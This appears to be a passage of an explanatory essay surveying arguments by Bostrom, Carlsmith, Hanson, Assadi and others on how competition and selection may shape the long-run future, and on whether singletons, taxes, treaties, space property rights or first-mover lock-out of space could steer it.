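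The West is a poor example of survival showing that something is good. Another reader noted that Western countries came to dominate through superior power, with genocide in the Americas and colonial conquest along the way, and that factory farming followed. Science made these countries better at achieving their aims, which were often terrible.

Much of the world has moved towards liberal values in modern history, which may also be a case of moral convergence. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks this happened because people discovered moral truths through intuition. Hopster (2019) replies in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical record fits antirealism better.

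Future agreement would be equally hard to interpret. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes fundamental moral disagreements as those that would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew the nonmoral facts. Competition could produce agreement without resolving these disagreements, because the dissenters might have left no descendants. If every surviving lineage believed that expansion was the highest good, that is what we would expect from selection, whether or not the belief was true.

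Moral truth could still make some difference. One of Buhler's critics observed that people regularly fail to meet most of his conditions, yet moral facts sometimes influence what they do, so meeting only some of the conditions may still help. Buhler accepted the point but noted that the more complex the moral truth is, the further from it we should expect agents to end up. Agents who knew the truth might even decide not to compete because of it. For example, the Danes could conclude that a war with France would do more harm than their settlements would do good, and stay at home, which would leave all of space to France.

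## Ways to stop or steer selection, and what they cost

A treaty limiting both countries' settlements would spare the Danes that choice, but someone would have to make France keep it. Premise 5 is that the competition lasts long enough for small advantages to compound, and that no one controls it. People or their successors might be able to make the second part false through politics.

### Banning variants or changing what pays

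Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents if competition would otherwise remove them. A society could stop their rivals from arising, or it could change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents do at least as well as anyone else. He rejects the first as a complete solution, because checks on copying do nothing about people who already want to multiply no matter what they must sacrifice. But he thinks bans could help where the danger is clear and the ban has few drawbacks, such as a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

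The other option works because fitness depends on the environment, which for social creatures includes laws and customs. A colder climate would favour Huxley's lichens over his oaks, and a tax code can similarly favour one kind of agent over another. Bostrom argues that how a society is organised partly determines who is strong, so this would not mean propping up the weak.

Bostrom prefers taxes to prohibitions. Banning uploads from outsourcing their mental abilities would waste a lot of productive work. A tax on outsourcing, with a subsidy for minds that keep their abilities, would preserve outsourcing where it was most useful. Not every niche would have to favour eudaemonic agents. If they owned all of an economy worth 100, and unconscious robots raised its value to 400 but kept half, the eudaemonic agents would have 200 instead of 100, even though their share had halved. Bostrom considers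 this an improvement, provided the robots don't go on to take the rest.

### Why a market would not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market without such a tax might fail to protect eudaemonic agents, even though people who value good lives can pay for them out of their own income, as they now pay for holidays.

One risk is that eudaemonic agents might not be able to keep their property. More productive agents could seize it in a coup or a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained. Even perfect protection of existing property would leave unclaimed resources in space to whoever reached them first.

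Eudaemonic agents' values also have to last. If some of these agents or their offspring become pure competitors, at least as many agents must change in the other direction to make up for it, and nothing in a market ensures this.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good: it benefits everyone who cares about it, even those who contributed nothing. Suppose a million people could secure good lives in the far future by contributing 1 unit each, and each values success at 5 units. If everyone contributes, each gains 4 units overall. But if each contribution raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth 0.000005 units to the person who makes it, so nobody contributes. Forethought discussed this problem in February 2026, using the term "moral public goods". A contract that took effect only once enough people had signed would help, although anyone who expected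 it to succeed without them could still refuse.

### A tax that cancels a growth advantage

In the two-lineage example, the faster lineage reinvests everything and grows at 1.01% a year, while the slower one spends about 1% of its income on good lives and grows at 1.00%. A 1% tax on the faster lineage's income would slow it to 1.00%, so neither would gain on the other.

A smaller tax is enough to keep the slower lineage from dwindling away if it receives the revenue and reinvests it. The two lineages then grow at the same rate when

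slower lineage's share of total wealth = tax rate / fraction of its own income spent on good lives.

A tax of 0.1% would hold the slower lineage at about 10% of total wealth, and a tax of 0.5% would hold it at about 50%. The balance is stable because if the slower lineage's share fell, there would be more taxpayers for each recipient, so the subsidy per head would rise and the lineage would recover. The same kind of frequency dependence protects rare variants in some ecosystems.

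But suppose that a few members of the faster lineage, with a millionth of the total wealth, move somewhere the government cannot tax them. If those who remain pay the 1% tax and the government spends it on good lives, the wealth of everyone under its rule grows at 1.00% a year. The emigrants' wealth still grows at 1.01%, so it matches that of everyone else combined after 138,000 years, which is as long as the faster lineage took to catch up in the original example without a tax.

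With the 0.1% tax, outsiders who spend nothing on good lives would need about 1.4 million years to overtake the society under the government's rule, because its people would spend only about a thousandth of their combined income on good lives. The more a society spends on good lives, the sooner such outsiders will overtake it.

These figures again do not account for the limits to growth. In space, the emigrants would gain mainly by reaching unclaimed stars first, as the faster settlers do in Hanson's model of the frontier.

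### The argument for a singleton

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A smaller power could protect eudaemonic agents within its borders, but doing so would reduce its output, and selection would resume between it and its rivals. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could accept the lower output.

A singleton could take forms other than an ordinary world government. Bostrom's examples include a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, and a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, because it could still step in if one went badly.

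Permanent alliances might protect eudaemonic agents in a war over resources, but a winning alliance would itself be a singleton if it enforced basic laws on its members and kept rivals from growing up inside it. Bostrom would rather create a singleton without the war. Somebody might use a weapon that killed everyone, and even if one side won, all sides would by then have spent heavily on weapons and lost lives and chances to work together.

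Distance makes the law hard to enforce. If settlers 100 light-years away broke it, the news would take a century to reach the government, and the government's orders would take another century to get back. Bostrom suggests designing every colonizing probe to want to obey a few basic laws, including one requiring it to give its successors the same desire. Safety standards would rise as technology improved, so that the chance of defection fell towards zero.

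The risk of defection would have to fall quickly. If there is a one in a thousand chance in each generation that some probe defects, the chance of getting through 10,000 generations without a defection is about one in 22,000. If the risk starts at one in a thousand but falls by 1% each generation, the chance that no probe ever defects is about 90%. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it had the technology to do this reliably.

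### What control could cost

Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably require a lot of control over competition, at least from locusts, but this frightens him. A government might have to forbid certain kinds of mind and limit settlement, reproduction, technology and weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

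Some of these powers might be needed even if no locust ever appeared. Carlsmith mentions agents who want to cause suffering, and technologies that would let anyone destroy everything. Forethought points to a list by the researcher Jordan Stone of ways one reckless civilisation might destroy every other within its reach, though all of them are scientifically uncertain.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone could control competition completely. Selection acts at many levels, and a government would have to anticipate conflicts and changes that nobody has seen before, and prevent bad changes in values without stopping people from learning. Selection would also act within the government, because officials would compete for its highest posts, and those who wanted power for its own sake might be the most likely to get them.

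A government strong enough to prevent all this could become a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2005 that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. In a later chapter, Caplan argues that a totalitarian world state could be much more stable. Its rulers would see no better way of life abroad, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind other countries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not move to another country.

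Even a well-meaning government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2021) asks whether a world without competing governments would be more like an ecosystem, which keeps producing new things, or an organism, which ages and dies. Large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them. Legal codes get more complex, older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate less, and empires fall. Hanson leaves the question open, and wonders whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

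These analogies give some reason to worry, but they also make permanent tyranny seem less likely, because a tyranny could decay too. If a singleton decayed until it collapsed, competition would resume, perhaps among successors with worse values than those its founders had tried to protect. While the singleton lasted, its mistakes could be hard to notice. If its constitution banned a kind of mind that would have lived well, for example, there would be no society without the ban to compare it with.

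Carlsmith warns against comparing the competitive future only with one's favourite form of control, because an attempt at control may produce something else. Suppose, for illustration, that open competition would lead to a future worth 20, good control to one worth 100, and tyranny to one worth −50. If an attempt at control could end only in good control or tyranny, it would be worth making if the chance of good control were above about 47%. Someone who expected competition to end in misery would accept a much greater risk of tyranny.

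### The temptation to stay at home

Steering evolution could also mean leaving most of the universe unsettled. In the blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a world government that managed overpopulation, economic competition and value drift would see independent colonies as a threat. Colonies could change the rules locally, and distant colonists could not share in governing without slowing it down. Worse, a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo everything the government had achieved. The government might therefore ban interstellar settlement beyond the distance it could manage. Hanson expects a long struggle between such governments and rebels trying to escape.

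One of his readers noted that thousands of people escape North Korea each year, even though it has the strictest limits on emigration of any country, and asked what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero for ever. A starship would be much harder to hide than a person crossing a river, at least while only a few places could launch one. The comparison becomes more worrying once many settled systems can each build ships.

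A civilisation that stayed at home would also be weak if it met one that had expanded. Hanson expects expanding alien civilisations to reach us in roughly a billion years, but thinks a government might give that distant danger little weight. Answering an audience question, Carlsmith conceded that a peaceful civilisation would lose to fully developed alien locusts or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. But he guesses that life is so rare that none is within reach. If he is right, a singleton faces much more danger from its own emigrants than from aliens.

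### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Assadi considers what could replace a world government. The paper defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could turn out well. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

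Assadi's historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered foragers and took their territory. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. Most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life, but nobody could decide for the whole species.

Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. If technology stopped improving, whatever practices gave an advantage at that point could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people or digital minds want, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would shape it according to their altered values. Rapid progress makes the danger harder to see, because a practice that suits one level of technology has little time to spread before the next level arrives.

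Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that people could ignore their competitors. The Andamanese had such an advantage until ships could reach their islands in the Indian Ocean, and they kept their way of life while farmers displaced foragers on the continents.

A world government could come about by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But if the country pulled ahead of the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach only about 76%. That would still be an enormous advantage, though a rival with nuclear weapons might be able to resist the country.

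Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. For example, someone might put the chance of no world government at 60%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing at 50%. Multiplying these gives at least an 18% chance of an evolutionary future. The bound assumes that such a future is certain if all three are missing, which is doubtful. If the first probes went straight to every reachable galaxy, for example, there might be too few generations for selection to change much.

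Assadi does not recommend a crash programme to prevent such a future. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, deliberate efforts may achieve little, and promoting a world government could make global tyranny more likely. Assadi suggests that coordination among independent powers may be more promising.

### Agreements without a ruler

People can sometimes manage a shared resource without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside police. Cooperating without an enforcer is harder for states. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might use its new territory to demand more, so the weaker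 one may prefer to fight now.

Technology might make such promises easier to trust. Countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi warns that one side might sabotage a joint machine, and cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote deceptive software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program looked legitimate, but it could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for weapons it had not dismantled.

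Property rights in space would be one such agreement. If everyone agreed in advance how to divide the stars, owners would have no reason to race for them and could spend part of their wealth on good lives without losing territory. Forethought describes the alternative as a free-for-all, which could set off the wasteful race that Hanson feared.

Existing law does not provide such a division. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other body in space. Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon without real property rights* (2026) describes the treaty as an obstacle to settlement. But legal rights do little good unless someone enforces them in time. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* describes settlers who staked premature claims in Oklahoma. By 1892 the land office had recorded roughly 5,000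 contested claims. The government usually cancelled the premature ones, but many claimants used up the land's resources or sold the land while their cases were pending. A settler in space could likewise burn a star before a court ruled, and the ruling could not restore it.

Experience close to Earth is not very encouraging either. In *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, the economist Alexander William Salter (2026) finds that neither markets nor governments have solved the problem of cluttered orbits. In 2016 he had argued that damage to a country's reputation would usually deter it from destroying spacecraft, but in 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites, leaving more than 1,500 trackable fragments. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it has weapons in orbit.

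Even secure property would not end selection entirely. Owners could still trade, and patient savers, as in Blume and Easley's models, would slowly accumulate what others chose to sell. Making some holdings impossible to sell would prevent this, but it would also stop future owners from correcting a bad division.

### Bargains between different values

Secure property would also let agents with different values trade. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that the future could go very well even if most people never shared the right values. If some people cared about doing what was best, they could bargain with others who wanted different things.

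Suppose two equally powerful groups are dividing our galaxy and 100 distant ones. The first group mainly wants to keep our galaxy wild, which it values at 80, and it values each distant galaxy at 0.2. The second wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people and values each galaxy at 1. If they split every galaxy equally, the first group gets 50 and the second gets 50.5. If the first group instead takes our galaxy and ten distant ones, it gets 82 and the second gets 90. Both do much better because they want different things.

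Bargains like this need partners who want something they can trade for, and locusts may not. Threats are another problem. One group could gain by threatening to create something the other hated, such as large amounts of suffering, and some of the threats might be carried out. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this as a serious danger. An agreement would therefore have to forbid threats as well as theft, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

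Bargaining also depends on power. Like reciprocity, it does little for those with nothing to offer, and a group has little reason to bargain if it expects to control everything soon.

### Whether a first mover could shut everyone else out

One country might be able to put itself in that position by controlling access to space. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) considers how. Industry on Earth will eventually reach limits, partly because its waste heat would warm the planet, while a square metre in some orbits receives five to seven times as much usable solar energy as one on the ground. A country that could expand in space while keeping its rivals on Earth might therefore outgrow all of them combined.

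A peaceful approach, called soft lock-out, would be to occupy the most useful orbits with data centres and claim the best sites on the Moon. This would add an estimated $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs. If a space industry cost about $1 trillion to build, the increase would be only 5% to 7%, which would slow a rival but not keep it out.

In a hard lock-out, the country would use force, putting interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they took off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system covering today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this, and is already pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defence system with similar abilities and an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

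A country that could afford the interceptors might still fail to keep rivals out. A rival could launch many rockets in quick succession, attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. The country would have to survive this long enough to build an industry in space that could outgrow the rest of the world. Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance that lock-out gives one country complete and lasting dominance. They give about an 85% chance to a large lead that lock-out increases only slightly and that a well-resourced rival could still recover from. In the remaining 10%, power in space reflects power on Earth.

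These percentages are judgements rather than calculations, but the reasoning behind them is sensible. The cost estimates suggest that lock-out is cheap enough to try, but a rival with nuclear weapons would have strong reasons to resist before it was too late. Even a 5% chance matters a great deal if the winner could then settle the reachable universe. The winner would become a singleton that the rest of humanity had not agreed to, and its leaders' values would prevail, ending selection among human values.

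Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode about the same question, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Parrack expects the country to build the means to keep others out of space but not to use them. The episode also discusses how this could affect a wider bargain between the United States and China, even if no race into space took place. China would have more to bargain with before US interceptors were in orbit than after.
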